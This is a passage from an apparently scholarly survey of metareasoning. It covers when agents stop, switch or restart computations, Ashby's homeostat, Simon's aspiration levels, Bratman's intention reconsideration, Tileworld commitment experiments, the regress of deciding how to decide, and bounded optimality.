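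An agent faces the same question when it carries out its plan, since it has to decide how often to check that the plan's assumptions still hold. In *Learning Monitoring Strategies to Compensate for Model Uncertainty*, Hansen and Cohen had already shown how to include a penalty for each check in a Markov decision process, so that an agent could calculate or learn when to check.

### Stopping without a profile

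Hansen and Zilberstein's monitor works well only if its profile is accurate. Building a profile can require solving more than a thousand sample problems to completion, which may take days or weeks if the problems are hard. A change to the algorithm or the computer requires building a new profile.

Svegliato and colleagues' 2018 method records the quality of the current answer about every tenth of a second, fits a curve to the record so far, and extends the curve to predict the rest of the run. One version continues the run if the next predicted answer is better than the current one after accounting for the extra time. The other continues if any later predicted answer is better by the same measure.

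They tested both on tours of 50 to 90 cities, measuring how much utility each rule lost compared with stopping at the ideal moment. The version that considered the whole predicted curve lost 1.1% to 1.6%, and Hansen and Zilberstein's equivalent, which used a prepared profile, lost 1.8% to 3.7%. The versions that looked only one step ahead lost 14% to 37% with the fitted curve and 34% to 57% with the profile. When a robot planned a safe path through a building or a mine, where improvement does slow down steadily, the one-step version scored within three points of the whole-curve version, with both in the eighties.

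A fitted curve can beat the monitor that Hansen and Zilberstein proved optimal because their proof assumes that the profile describes the algorithm exactly. In practice, the profile averages over different problems, sorts quality and time into a few coarse bins, and reflects the processor and memory conditions under which it was compiled. The curve avoids these defects because it is fitted to the problem being solved. Only its general shape is fixed in advance, and the researchers chose that shape because anytime algorithms usually show diminishing returns.

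Svegliato, Sharma and Zilberstein, in *A Model-Free Approach to Meta-Level Control of Anytime Planning*, drop the prediction of quality as well. Their controller learns by reinforcement. At each check the state is the current quality and the time, and there are two actions, stop and continue. Continuing earns the change in utility since the last check, and stopping earns nothing. Over a run these rewards add up to the utility of the final answer, because each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

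(U₁ − U₀) + (U₂ − U₁) + … + (Uₙ − Uₙ₋₁) = Uₙ − U₀

A controller that maximizes its total reward stops at the best time, even if that means receiving some negative rewards while the algorithm stalls. It begins by choosing at random whether to stop or continue, and trains on 5,000 problems. It learns to estimate, for each solution quality and time, how much more utility will come from continuing. At run time, it compares this estimate with the one for stopping and chooses the option with the higher estimate.

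When the learned controller stored its estimates in a smooth function, it lost 2% to 7% on the tour problems, while a controller that planned with a profile lost 9% to 15%. It also did better than the profile-based controller on scheduling, on assigning facilities to sites, and on the robot. But when it stored a separate number for each combination of quality and time, it lost 14% to 18% on the scheduling problems, where the profile-based controller lost less than 6%. Five thousand problems presumably gave it little or no experience with many of those combinations. The smooth function, which generalizes from each state to similar ones, worked better than separate numbers on every problem, though even with separate numbers the learned controller did better than the profile-based one on assigning facilities and on the robot.

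The proof that this approach can find the best stopping policy also requires the next change in quality to depend only on the current quality and time. The controller would therefore treat two runs the same if both had a quality of 60 after two minutes, even if one had climbed steadily and the other had been at 60 for the last ninety seconds. To distinguish them, its designers would have to add something to the state, such as the time since the last improvement.

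### From stopping to switching

All these controllers decide when to end a run. An agent with a second method can use the same kind of controller to decide when to switch to it, by treating the second method as what it would do with the time saved. An agent can also switch well without such a controller.

In the earlier example, an agent is trying to settle a statement about whole numbers. If it looks only for a proof or only for a counterexample, it can run forever, because at most one of the two exists. If it alternates between the two searches, giving each a minute at a time, it will finish whenever either search would, and it will take at most about twice as long as the right one would have taken alone. With k methods, the factor is k. Researchers call such a set of methods an algorithm portfolio. The agent must be able to pause and resume each method, but it doesn't need to estimate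 whether the statement is true or how close it is to a proof.

Other portfolios use estimates. SATzilla, a program for problems in propositional logic, measures features of each problem and picks the solver it predicts will be fastest. When the prediction is good, this saves most of the time that taking turns would waste.

Sometimes the better alternative to the current attempt is the same method started afresh. Many search programs make random choices, and an unlucky early choice can trap a run in a hopeless region for hours. Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman analysed this case in 1993 for programs whose answers are always right but whose running time is random. If the designer knows the probabilities of the different running times, the best schedule is to pick one cut-off and restart whenever a run reaches it. Without that knowledge, they proposed running the program for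 these lengths of time, starting afresh each time:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

Each stage of the sequence repeats all the runs so far and then adds one twice as long as the longest. The first seven runs are four of length 1, two of length 2 and one of length 4, which gives each length 4 units of time. By the end of the next stage, each of four lengths has had 8 units. Because every cut-off gets an equal share, the agent is never far from having given enough time to whichever one suits the program.

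Two invented programs show what this buys. The lucky program finishes in 1 minute one time in ten and otherwise takes 1,000 minutes. The steady program always takes 64 minutes. These are the average times to an answer:

| Schedule | Lucky program | Steady program |
|---|---|---|
| Never restart | 900 minutes | 64 minutes |
| Restart every minute | 10 minutes | never finishes |
| Restart with doubled lengths (1, 2, 4, 8, …) | about 715 minutes | 127 minutes |
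| Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman's sequence | about 17 minutes | 448 minutes |

The universal sequence is never the best choice in the table, but it is the only one that is tolerable in the first column and not disastrous in the second. Doubling, which was ideal for contracts, does badly on the lucky program. A longer contract gives a better answer, but a longer run of the lucky program is still only one try at a one-in-ten chance.

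For the steady program, the overhead comes from the shorter runs. By the end of the first 64-minute run, the sequence has spent 64 minutes on each of seven run lengths, or 448 minutes in total. The number of lengths grows with the logarithm of the time needed, and the general guarantee has a logarithmic factor too. If the best schedule designed with full knowledge of the program takes ℓ minutes on average, the universal sequence takes at most a constant multiple of ℓ × log ℓ. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman also proved that no schedule fixed without such knowledge can improve on this bound for every program by more than a constant factor.

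The guarantee covers fresh starts that are independent of each other. A mathematician's failed attempt often produces a lemma, which a schedule that discards all earlier work would lose. Such a schedule could also abandon a proof one minute before completion. *QED* reports that language models abandon strategies in the middle of hard proofs. This failure would look much the same from outside whether the models had misjudged the proof or had never judged it.

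### What is left to decide at run time

These mechanisms differ mainly in how much of the decision the designer has already made:

| Mechanism | Settled beforehand | Decided during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Timer set from a profile | The stopping time | Nothing |
| Doubling contracts | The length of every run | Nothing; the interruption comes from outside |
| Hansen and Zilberstein's monitor | What to do at each quality and time | Which entry applies |
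| Fitted curve | The curve's general shape and the interval between checks | The prediction, and whether continuing is worthwhile |
| Learned stop-or-continue controller | What the state includes, and estimates from past problems | Which stored estimate is higher |
| Universal restart sequence | The order and length of the runs | Nothing |

When a mechanism weighs quality against time, the designer also sets the penalty for time. In the robot experiment, with the same planner and stopping rule, the robot took a dangerous route between the boxes in its way when the penalty was high and a safe route around them when it was low.

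An observer could distinguish some of these mechanisms by replacing the current answer with a much worse one halfway through a run. A timer or a restart sequence would still stop at the same time. The other mechanisms might all respond, so this test wouldn't distinguish a precomputed table from a prediction made during the run. Slowing the computer down would be more informative. The fitted curve would flatten within the same run, changing the prediction. The learned controller would adjust over many problems. When Svegliato and colleagues changed the number of cities, it took up to about 1,000. The monitor's table would stay the same until someone recompiled it.

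## Fixed triggers and commitment to plans

A restart sequence follows its timetable whatever happens during the run. An agent with a fixed trigger responds to events, but it never estimates whether changing strategy would be worthwhile.

### Ashby's homeostat

The British psychiatrist Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, described a machine that works this way. He wanted to know how a nervous system made of ordinary physical parts could learn behaviour that suits its surroundings. A kitten may spit at its first fire or walk almost into it, but later it settles at a distance that keeps it warm. Ashby's explanation starts from "essential variables", quantities such as blood pressure that must stay within limits for the animal to survive.

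In the machine, the homeostat, the angles of four pivoted magnets play this part. Each unit sends the other three a current proportional to its own magnet's distance from the centre, so moving one magnet moves the others, and they push back on the first. The strength and direction of the currents determine whether the pushing returns the magnets to the centre or drives them further away. A rotary switch in each unit controls some of these currents. It has 25 positions, with values that Ashby took from a table of random numbers, so four switches give 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. The machine then works like this:

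1. The magnets move under the currents that the present switch positions allow.
2. If they settle near the centre, the switches stay where they are, and the machine corrects small disturbances.
3. If a magnet swings about 45° from the centre, a relay closes and that unit's switch moves to its next position.
4. If the magnet is still past the limit two or three seconds later, the switch moves again, and it goes on moving until the magnet comes back within range.

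In one demonstration, Ashby reversed a connection so that a unit pushed its own magnet outwards. The first new switch position brought the magnet back. He reversed the connection again, and three positions failed before a fourth worked.

The machine doesn't compare settings or record which ones have failed. It replaces a setting only when that setting drives a magnet past the limit, so it keeps the first one that works rather than the best one. It can also discard a good setting. Ashby describes a case in which a new setting has a stable resting point, but the previous setting has left the machine in a state from which the new one moves it further from that point.

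In return, the machine can recover from faults that nobody foresaw. An ordinary automatic pilot connected backwards to an aeroplane's ailerons keeps making every roll worse. A homeostat in its place would make the roll worse only until the tilt reached the limit, and would then change settings until one levelled the plane. Ashby tested this by joining two of the magnets with a glass fibre, which he hadn't thought of when he built the machine. It found settings that were stable with the fibre in place.

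Blind switching is slow. Suppose each setting has a one-in-ten chance of suiting any given environment, and the machine takes a second on average to find one that suits a single environment. Ashby calculated that it would take about a minute and a half to find a setting that suits three environments, and 3.2 billion centuries to find one that suits twenty. He concluded that a brain can't be one large homeostat, and that its parts must adapt with some independence from each other. If the pause between trials is too short, the machine also abandons settings before they have had time to work, and if it is too long, a bad setting can do serious damage.

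Evolution may shorten the search by putting the trials in a useful order. Ashby quotes the biologist H. S. Jennings on *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives in a tube. When Jennings sent a cloud of irritating particles at it, it first bent aside, then briefly reversed the current of water that brings its food, then contracted into the tube, and finally broke loose and swam away. The early responses barely interrupt its feeding, while the last means abandoning its tube. Trying responses in this order gives an animal some of the benefit of weighing its options without having to compare them.

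### Good enough

*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, published by the economist Simon in 1955, proposed that people often choose in a similar way. A person sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, rather than ranking them all, and looks for an action that leads only to satisfactory ones. Psychologists call the boundary between the two the aspiration level. In Simon's example, someone selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable. She would rather have $25,000, but offers may arrive one at a time, and she has to answer each before she sees the next. Simon points out that she also doesn't have to estimate the cost of gathering more information.

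Eight moves by each player in the middle of a chess game can unfold in about 10²⁴ ways. When Simon examined two middle-game positions by looking only for a clearly winning line, he had to consider fewer than 100 sequences of moves.

The number may still come from a calculation. Suppose offers are spread evenly between $10,000 and $20,000, and waiting for another one costs the seller $1,250. If she has an offer of r dollars, the next one will improve on it by an average of (20,000 − r)²/20,000 dollars, counting a lower offer as no improvement. This average gain equals the cost of waiting when r is 15,000, so $15,000 is the best price to hold out for. Once she or her agent has worked this out, she has a compiled rule and need only compare each offer with $15,000.

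If the market falls and no offer exceeds $14,000, a seller following this rule will wait forever. Simon therefore let the aspiration level fall when satisfactory options are hard to find and rise when they are easy to find. If the seller lowers her minimum price by $500 after each offer she refuses, then after three refusals she wants $13,500 and has some chance of selling. But even in the old market, three offers in a row would be below $15,000 one time in eight, and she would then lower her price for no good reason. An agent working on a proof could likewise keep any method that yields a new lemma every hour, and lower that standard when none does. It would run the same risk of settling too soon after a run of bad luck.

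### Why plans resist reconsideration

Unlike Simon's seller, who loses nothing by dropping an unsatisfactory offer, an agent often loses something by dropping a plan, because it has arranged other things around it. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, the philosopher Bratman gives two reasons for settling on a course of action ahead of time. An agent may not have time to deliberate when it has to act, and a settled plan lets it coordinate with other people and with its own later actions. An agent that keeps reconsidering its plans gets neither benefit, so for Bratman the default is not to reconsider.

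Suppose a woman has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert, and finds at the door that the tickets are more expensive than she expected. If she reconsidered, she might still choose the theatre. She might prefer the concert, but not by enough to justify the effort of rethinking and rearranging whatever depended on her first choice. Or the concert might be enough better to justify it. She would like to reconsider only when it is worth the effort, but she can't regularly stop to work out whether it is without, as Bratman puts it, "getting hopelessly tangled up". Most people instead rely on habits of noticing certain things and ignoring others.

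Such a habit can be rational even when it leads to a bad result. Suppose that rethinking subtracts 2 units, and that one surprise in ten would lead to a change of plan worth 10. Rethinking at every surprise then yields 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1 on average, so it is better to carry on each time. One time in ten, this habit deprives her of a net gain of 8. Bratman holds that she still acted reasonably on that occasion, because the habit's long-run effects justify following it. Those effects include more than saved effort. Friends make more arrangements with someone who keeps them, and a writer can justify the early sacrifices for a book only if she expects not to drop it at the first excuse.

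The objection is that this justifies stubbornness. J. J. C. Smart had raised the same objection in ethics against rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the rules with the best consequences, even when breaking one would do more good. Smart argued that if consequences are the only reason for having a rule, it is "superstitious rule-worship" to obey it when one can see that the consequences will be worse. Someone who sees that her plan has become bad but keeps to it because keeping to plans generally works seems to make the same mistake.

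Bratman replies that the habits apply only to unclear cases. If it is obvious to the agent that reconsidering would be worthwhile, and she has no special reason to distrust her own judgement, she has to reconsider, whatever her habits are.

Edward McClennen thinks this concedes too much. He uses Gregory Kavka's puzzle, in which a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, really intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes some hours of sickness, and the billionaire pays before it is time to drink. People who know they will reconsider in the afternoon can't form the intention, so they get nothing, while people who always carry out their intentions get the million and then get sick. McClennen concludes that it is rational to drink. Bratman disagrees, because drinking gains nothing once the money has been paid, but he suspects that McClennen may be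 right about machines. The designer of an artificial agent can build in whichever policy has the best long-run results, without having to justify each action to herself as she performs it. So a machine that persists with an obviously bad plan may be following a rule that its designer had good reasons to choose.

### What a cheap trigger can detect

In his reply to Smart, Bratman assumes that an agent can recognize obvious cases without effort, so some part of the agent has to pick them out. *Plans and resource-bounded practical reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turns his theory into a design for an artificial agent. By default, the agent ignores options that conflict with its current plans. A component called the filter override can let through one of these options, which the agent then deliberates about and may still reject.

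Cariani argues in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that the component that decides when to reconsider must use much less computation than deliberation does, or the agent might as well deliberate about everything. It must therefore make mistakes, since deliberation would have no purpose if a simpler check could always predict its outcome. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when a conflicting option is valuable enough in a single respect that takes almost no computation to assess. For instance, someone with tickets for a Broadway musical learns that a favourite artist is playing near home that night, and the artist's name alone is enough to make them reconsider. A trigger like this could miss an option that is somewhat better in every respect but not outstanding in any.

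### Bold and cautious agents

How readily an agent should reconsider its plans is partly an empirical question. To study it, Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, built a simulated world in which a robot on a grid scores points by filling holes. They expected the best policy to depend on the agent's environment. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version to compare bold agents, which finish a plan before reconsidering it, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. They varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents when it changed fast.

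In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge ran a similar comparison in 2001 on a 20-by-20 grid, where an agent scored by reaching holes before they vanished. Holes lasted between 240 and 960 time steps, the rate of change ranged from 1 to 80, and forming a plan took 0, 1, 2 or 4 time steps. They measured the agent's score as a fraction of the score it could have achieved.

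When planning took no time, the bold agent did better up to a rate of change of about 28, and the cautious agent did better above that. The bold agent's lead in slowly changing worlds is puzzling, because the cautious agent lost no time by replanning. Schut and Wooldridge offer only the intuition that a plan is worth keeping when little is likely to change. Longer planning times hurt the cautious agent more because it plans before every move. If planning takes 4 steps and the hole is 10 squares away, the bold agent arrives after 14 steps and the cautious agent after 50.

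Both policies are fixed in advance. Schut and Wooldridge wanted an agent that could set its own level of commitment as it went, so they had it estimate the value of deliberating, following Russell and Wefald. In the grid world this comes down to a short test. The agent reconsiders when

d > D / n

where d is the distance to the hole it is heading for, D is the average distance to a square on the grid, and n is its estimate of how many holes have appeared since it last deliberated. If D is 10 and n is 2, the agent reconsiders when its target is 7 squares away and carries on when it is 3 squares away.

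With free planning, this adaptive agent beat both of the others at every rate of change. As planning took longer, its score came close to the bold agent's, although when planning took 4 steps it used far fewer moves to reach a similar score. The agent also became less committed to its plans as planning took longer. Bratman's argument suggests the opposite, since he defends commitment on the ground that reconsidering takes time and effort. Schut and Wooldridge explain the result by noting that more holes appear and vanish during a long planning period, which gives the agent reason to replan sooner. But the test above, unlike their general theory, does not subtract the time that deliberation takes, so the agent may simply have been replanning too often. It also relied on its designers for accurate figures on how often holes appear.

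### Where the goal enters

Suppose the house seller suddenly needs the money by Friday. She would take an offer of $14,900 if she recalculated the value of waiting, but if she only compares offers with $15,000, she will refuse it and keep refusing offers below $15,000 until something makes her change that number. Her goal determined the trigger when she or her agent chose it, but plays no part when she accepts or refuses an offer.

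The same gap explains several failures that Ashby collected. Animals spit out strychnine, which is bitter, but have no defence against an equally deadly poison that has no taste. He also cites a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. Several times her mother smelt burning and found her leaning against a hot stove. The girl lacked the signal that would have made her move, though she needed to avoid burns as much as any other child.

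In some of these agents, the goal plays a limited part in the switch. Bratman's planner has to reconsider when the gain is obvious, so a large enough change in what she wants can override her habits. Schut and Wooldridge's agent compares two distances when it chooses, and distance matters only because the agent scores by reaching holes. The homeostat has no such provision and will abandon a setting that was working well if an operator holds one of its magnets past 45°.

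## Who decides how to decide

A house seller who holds out for $15,000 is using a number that she or her real estate agent worked out beforehand. Working it out took time, and she could have done it carefully, roughly or not at all. So she first had to decide how to set the number, and perhaps how to make that decision. An agent that calculates the value of each computation has the same problem, because estimating that value is another computation.

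### The regress argument

The argument that this leads to trouble runs as follows:

1. To choose a strategy rationally, an agent has to reason about which strategy is best.
2. This reasoning takes time or other resources, and the agent could do more of it, do less of it, or do it differently.
3. How to reason is therefore one of the agent's choices, and a rational agent makes that choice rationally too.
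4. That takes further reasoning, which also uses resources and which the agent also has to choose.
5. There is always another level, so a rational agent could never begin.

In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) describes someone deciding how much to save for retirement. At first her options are just sums of money. But she could deliberate before picking one, so her options should also include ways of deliberating, and then ways of choosing among those. The same reason for expanding the list applies each time, so there is no natural place to stop.

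People do stop deliberating about how to decide, and there is no regress problem about how they manage to act, because any physical agent has finitely many levels of deliberation. The dispute is over whether an agent that stops can count as rational. In *Deciding How to Decide*, Smith (1991) asked whether there is a regress problem at all. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Lin takes the task to be explaining what would make stopping rational.

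The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that intelligent action cannot always need intelligent planning beforehand, because that planning would itself need earlier planning, in an infinite regress. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, replies that some infinite regresses are harmless. For example, game theorists assume without difficulty that two players know the rules of a game, that each knows the other knows them, and so on forever. Mongin calls a regress of decisions harmless if it converges, meaning that beyond some level, further levels do not change the decision.

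### A firm that pays its planners

Mongin then describes a case that doesn't converge, adapting a more abstract model that he and Bernard Walliser published in 1988. A firm's best output depends on the wage, so its best rule might be "produce 100 units if the wage is low and 60 if it is high". The firm pays programmers to apply its rules, and Mongin assumes that rules with more distinct decisions cost more.

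"Always produce 100" gives the same output as the firm's original rule for less money on a low-wage day, and "always produce 60" does so on a high-wage day. Once the firm counts the expense of its original rule, it should therefore replace it with "use 'always 100' if the wage is low and 'always 60' if it is high". But this new rule also contains two distinct decisions, so the firm should replace it with a cheaper one once it counts the new rule's expense. This repeats at every level because each calculation includes the expense of the level below but not its own. Mongin shows that, under his assumption, the regress never converges unless the best output is the same at every wage. He concludes that optimizing can be irrational, since an agent that applies the principle of optimizing to its own use of that principle has to keep overturning the result.

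The example is less damaging than it sounds. If the two constant rules are equally expensive, the firm produces 100 units on every low-wage day, whichever level it consults, and only the rule it uses to reach that output keeps changing. The firm also has to know that 100 is the right output for a low wage before it can pick "always 100", and most of the work of deciding went into finding that out. Mongin notes that the result depends on the wage affecting expenses at every level, and he offers it as an argument rather than an impossibility theorem.

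### Lipman's closed hierarchy

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, looks for a description of the agent's problem that needs no further level of deciding how to decide. In his example, an agent can take $100 or a prize that is worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent can see the number, so it has all the information it needs to work out the answer, but it doesn't know the answer yet. It could test the number on a computer, or first buy a book of algorithms. Each option adds uncertainty, such as how long the test would take, and more ways to reduce it.

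Lipman starts with the set of actions, D₀, and everything the agent is unsure of about them, S₀. The next set, D₁ = D(S₀), contains every procedure that computes something about S₀ and then acts, along with the original actions. S₁ adds the uncertainty about these procedures, D₂ = D(S₁) adds the ways to reduce it, and so on. The hierarchy closes if it reaches a set of options D, with uncertainty S, such that

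D = D(S)

This set already contains every way of reducing the uncertainty about its own members.

Lipman proves that such a set exists under two main conditions. Adding options must not change how the agent perceives its existing options. There must also be a limit, possibly an infinite one, on how many levels of uncertainty a single computation can draw on. If every conceivable computation were allowed, there would always be more procedures than the description of the agent's uncertainty could cover.

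Reaching the closed set usually takes more than levels 1, 2, 3 and so on. A procedure could use a computation from level 1, then one from level 2, and continue in this way without belonging to any numbered level. Lipman therefore uses transfinite ordinals, which extend the numbering past all the whole numbers. The ordinary levels are enough if each computation has finitely many possible results and draws on finitely many levels, and the number of steps has a finite limit.

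Once the hierarchy closes, the agent takes the option it perceives as best and has no further choice to make. Economists can therefore assume, without contradiction, that an agent of limited rationality uses the procedure it considers best. But the agent's perceptions can be badly wrong, and no procedure can resolve all the uncertainty about itself. The proof also gives no method for constructing the closed set.

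Thorstad objects that a problem with transfinitely many levels has little to do with the problems limited agents face, since each level is much harder to solve than the last and higher levels soon add little benefit. Lipman would reply that only the modeller, not the agent, works through the levels. That reply protects the theorem from the objection, but it also means the theorem can't explain how an agent stops deliberating.

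### Stopping where the choice is cheap

An agent could stop at a level where choosing takes almost no effort. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, work out a case in which a program can spend time reorganizing a problem so that its main method solves it faster. The total time is

t = t_e + t_m + t_mm

where t_e is the time for running the method, t_m is the time for planning how to run it, and t_mm is the time for deciding how to divide the rest.

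They first leave out the planning. The value of the answer after t_e seconds is 1 − e^(−k × t_e), which rises quickly and then levels off near 1. With k = 0.1 and a penalty of 0.04 per second, the program should run for 9.16 seconds, for a net value of 0.23. If the penalty doubles, it should run for only 2.23 seconds, and the net value falls to 0.02. Both net values include the penalty for the 0.01 seconds it takes to find the stopping time.

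In another of their models, planning speeds up the method. In its simplest version, the value of the answer is 1 − 1/(K × t_e), where the speed K starts at k₀ and rises by l for each second of planning. If each second subtracts c, the best division is

t_m = [(l²/c)^(1/3) − k₀] / l

t_e = t_m + k₀/l

When the first formula gives a negative number, the program should skip planning and recalculate its running time. With k₀ = 2 and l = 1, and ignoring t_mm, the results are:

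| Penalty per second | Planning | Running the method | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8 seconds | 10 seconds | 0.972 |
| 0.008 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.896 |
| 0.125 | none | 2 seconds | 0.5 |

Applying the formula takes the same short time however long the program then plans. If that time is 0.01 seconds and the penalty is 0.001 per second, the total penalty for applying it is 0.00001. If the formula is right, another level could save at most that much, so adding one would be pointless.

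The loss is far larger if the formula is wrong. If planning doesn't speed up this particular problem at all, a program that follows the first row of the table gets 0.932, when it could have had 0.955 by not planning. The difference is more than 2,000 times the penalty for using the formula. A quick decision can still have large consequences, so speed alone doesn't justify stopping. The agent also needs some reason to trust the constants, which here come from measurements the designers make in advance.

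### Working out the upper level in advance

If a designer spends 100 hours measuring those constants for a program that will use them a million times, the measuring takes 0.36 seconds per use. A great deal of analysis can therefore be worthwhile for a compiled rule.

But the designer also had to decide how long to spend on the analysis, and she may have picked 100 hours because of a deadline or out of habit. Precomputing the upper level moves the regress from the agent to the designer, who has more time. Mongin considers a similar routine, in which an agent optimizes up to some level and from there on accepts whatever the level below recommends. This routine converges trivially, but he doesn't count it as optimization, and it may be grossly inefficient.

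### Denying that every choice needs a prior choice

Another view is that a rational agent doesn't have to choose how it reasons. Someone who multiplies two numbers by the method she learned at school is reasoning well if the method is reliable, even if she has never compared it with another. On this view, stopping is rational when the procedure the agent happens to use suits its situation.

This makes rationality partly a matter of luck, since an agent could have a good procedure by accident. That is a serious objection if the aim is to give the agent credit for its choices. It matters less if the aim is to explain why the agent changed strategy, which requires knowing what mechanism it has and how it got it.

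A good procedure can produce a bad result, as Bratman's habits of reconsideration can. Thorstad discusses a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Checking every quick answer would take too much effort, so someone with a sensible policy about when to check will still miss some mistakes. Thorstad therefore wants to assess the policy and the answer separately, rather than call an answer rational because a rational policy produced it.

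### How hard the ideal upper level is

These replies matter more because an agent generally can't easily compute the best way to use its thinking time. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm study three problems of this kind and prove that each is at least NP-hard, so a fast method for any of them would also provide a fast method for every problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check. A method is "fast" here if its running time grows only as a polynomial in the length of the problem's description. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem.

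- **Dividing time among several problems.** A newspaper company has a few hours to improve its delivery routes in three cities. With five hours, its best plan is to spend three on the first city and two on the second. With six, it should ignore both and spend all its time on the third. The general problem is NP-complete (NP-hard, with solutions that are quick to check), even if the company knows exactly what each hour would save. It becomes easy if returns always diminish, but many algorithms have a set-up period in which nothing improves.
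- **Deciding which options to investigate.** A robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at three different sites, and has time to test two of them. It should test for silver first, then for gold if it finds silver and for copper if it doesn't. This problem is NP-hard even if the agent can test each option only once and every option turns out to be worth −1, 0 or 1.
- **Deciding which questions to ask.** A robot at the edge of a gap needs to know whether it faces a staircase, a hole or a canyon. If it has time for only one test, dropping something and listening for it to land is useless, because no result would settle the matter. If it has time for two, this is the best test to start with. The problem is NP-hard when each state of the world allows only one answer to each question. When it allows several, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe is harder still.

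A theorem in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* seems to suggest the opposite. It states that finding the best policy for when to plan and when to act is at most polynomially harder than running the planner to completion. The proof involves running the planner to completion, recording every internal state it passes through, and pairing each one with every state of the world. A planner with 1,000 internal states in a world with 500 states gives 500,000 pairs. Each pair is a state in a meta-level decision process, which standard methods solve in time polynomial in its size.

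The results are compatible because their measures of difficulty differ. Conitzer and Sandholm compare the time metareasoning needs with the length of the problem's description, while in the theorem that time is relative to the planner's running time. If the planner takes exponential time, the metareasoning may too.

An agent with a single planner that goes through its states in a fixed order only has to decide when to pause the planner. An agent with 20 algorithms, each with 10 stages, has to decide how to divide its time among them, and could reach 10²⁰ combinations of progress.

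The theorem is also of little practical help. An agent that followed the proof would have to finish planning to find out when it should have stopped, and would need to know in advance how its planner will progress. Because the metareasoning takes appreciably longer than the planning, the agent would also have to divide its time between the two, which starts the regress again. None of this rules out approximations, and Conitzer and Sandholm say that they are not arguing against metareasoning.

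### Judging the whole program

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a different standard in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They don't require an agent to choose each computation rationally. Instead they ask how well its whole program performs on the machine that runs it. A program is bounded optimal if it achieves the highest value of

V(program, machine, environments)

among all the programs that the machine can run, where V is the average utility that the program achieves across a specified class of environments.

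Suppose an agent has ten minutes for each of 100 mathematical statements. A program that only looks for proofs settles 50 statements. A program that spends two minutes estimating which method will work, and then uses it, settles 60. A program that looks for a proof for four minutes and, if it finds none, always switches to looking for a counterexample settles 65. If the machine can run only these three programs, the third is bounded optimal, although it never reasons about whether to switch. It will sometimes abandon a nearly finished proof, but it is still bounded optimal unless another program the machine can run does better overall.

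A small change to the machine can change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define a looser standard. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it matches the best program on hard enough problems. The doubling schedule for contract algorithms has a guarantee of this kind, with a factor of four.

Bounded optimality removes the regress from the definition of a rational agent, because a program can be the best one without anyone having chosen it. Finding that program may still be much harder than any problem the agent will face. Which program is best also depends on the environments. If most of the statements were true, with proofs that take eight minutes to find, the four-minute timer would be a poor rule.

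### Selection from outside

In practice, an agent's procedures come from a designer, from evolution or from training. Evolution can improve a way of deciding without any reasoning about how to decide. If animals that hesitate too long before fleeing leave fewer offspring, later generations will hesitate less, even though nothing compared the benefits of different hesitation times. The regress ends with natural selection because natural selection is not a choice. Designers do make choices, including how to train a program, but they make them with brains that evolved.

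Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as two nested processes. An inner process, such as a brain or a company's planning department, learns fast but can be misguided. An outer process, such as death or bankruptcy, is slow and wasteful but responds to actual results. In one example, 30 agents learned to play capture the flag. Each learned quickly from points it earned during a match, although an agent could collect many points and still lose. After each set of matches, the outer process replaced weak agents with altered copies of those that won more. It also adjusted each agent's rewards, and agents whose rewards didn't help them win tended to disappear.

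An outer process can also produce a rule for changing strategy. The essay describes training a network on a maze where the reward is on the left or the right and occasionally changes sides. Calculating the best response to every possible history would be a huge task, but the trained network may do nearly as well by counting its recent failures and changing direction after a certain number.

However, selection can improve a way of deciding only if successful agents pass it on. Branwen points out that companies vary and go bankrupt but can't copy themselves. A new division may have none of the habits that made its parent successful, so good management doesn't spread through an industry the way a useful gene spreads through a species. Cultures rarely die out, and their practices change much faster than selection could act on them, so a harmful medical tradition can last for centuries.

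Even where copying is exact, the outcome may carry too little information to correct a bad rule. Bankruptcy is a single result of millions of decisions, and a profitable company can keep a bad rule for abandoning projects because the rest of its business makes up for it. Rare faults are especially hard to remove. If a switching rule fails in one run out of 10,000, and training compares agents over 1,000 runs each, an agent with the fault has about a 90% chance of never showing it. Training also cannot correct a fault that appears only in conditions that never arise during training. The inner process may also come to pursue something other than what the outer process selects for.

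Correction from outside the agent also arrives late. Evolution plays no part while an animal is deciding whether to flee, and a large company can take decades to fail. A program that leaves training with a bad rule for when to give up will keep using it until something in the program overrides the rule or someone retrains or replaces the program.

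## Controllers that are learned

Training can give a program a good rule for when to give up as well as a bad one. Usually, the designer rewards the agent for succeeding at its task, subtracts a penalty for the computation it uses, and lets it decide when to think. Hay and colleagues' best policy maximizes much the same score, but training finds an approximate policy by trial and error. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* points out that finding the exact policy takes so much computation that one founder of rational metareasoning eventually abandoned the approach.

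### How people learn which method to use

People face the same problem whenever they know several ways to do something. Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy selection as rational metareasoning*, propose that people learn to predict how well each method will do from features of the problem in front of them. They then use the method with the best predicted balance of benefit and cost:

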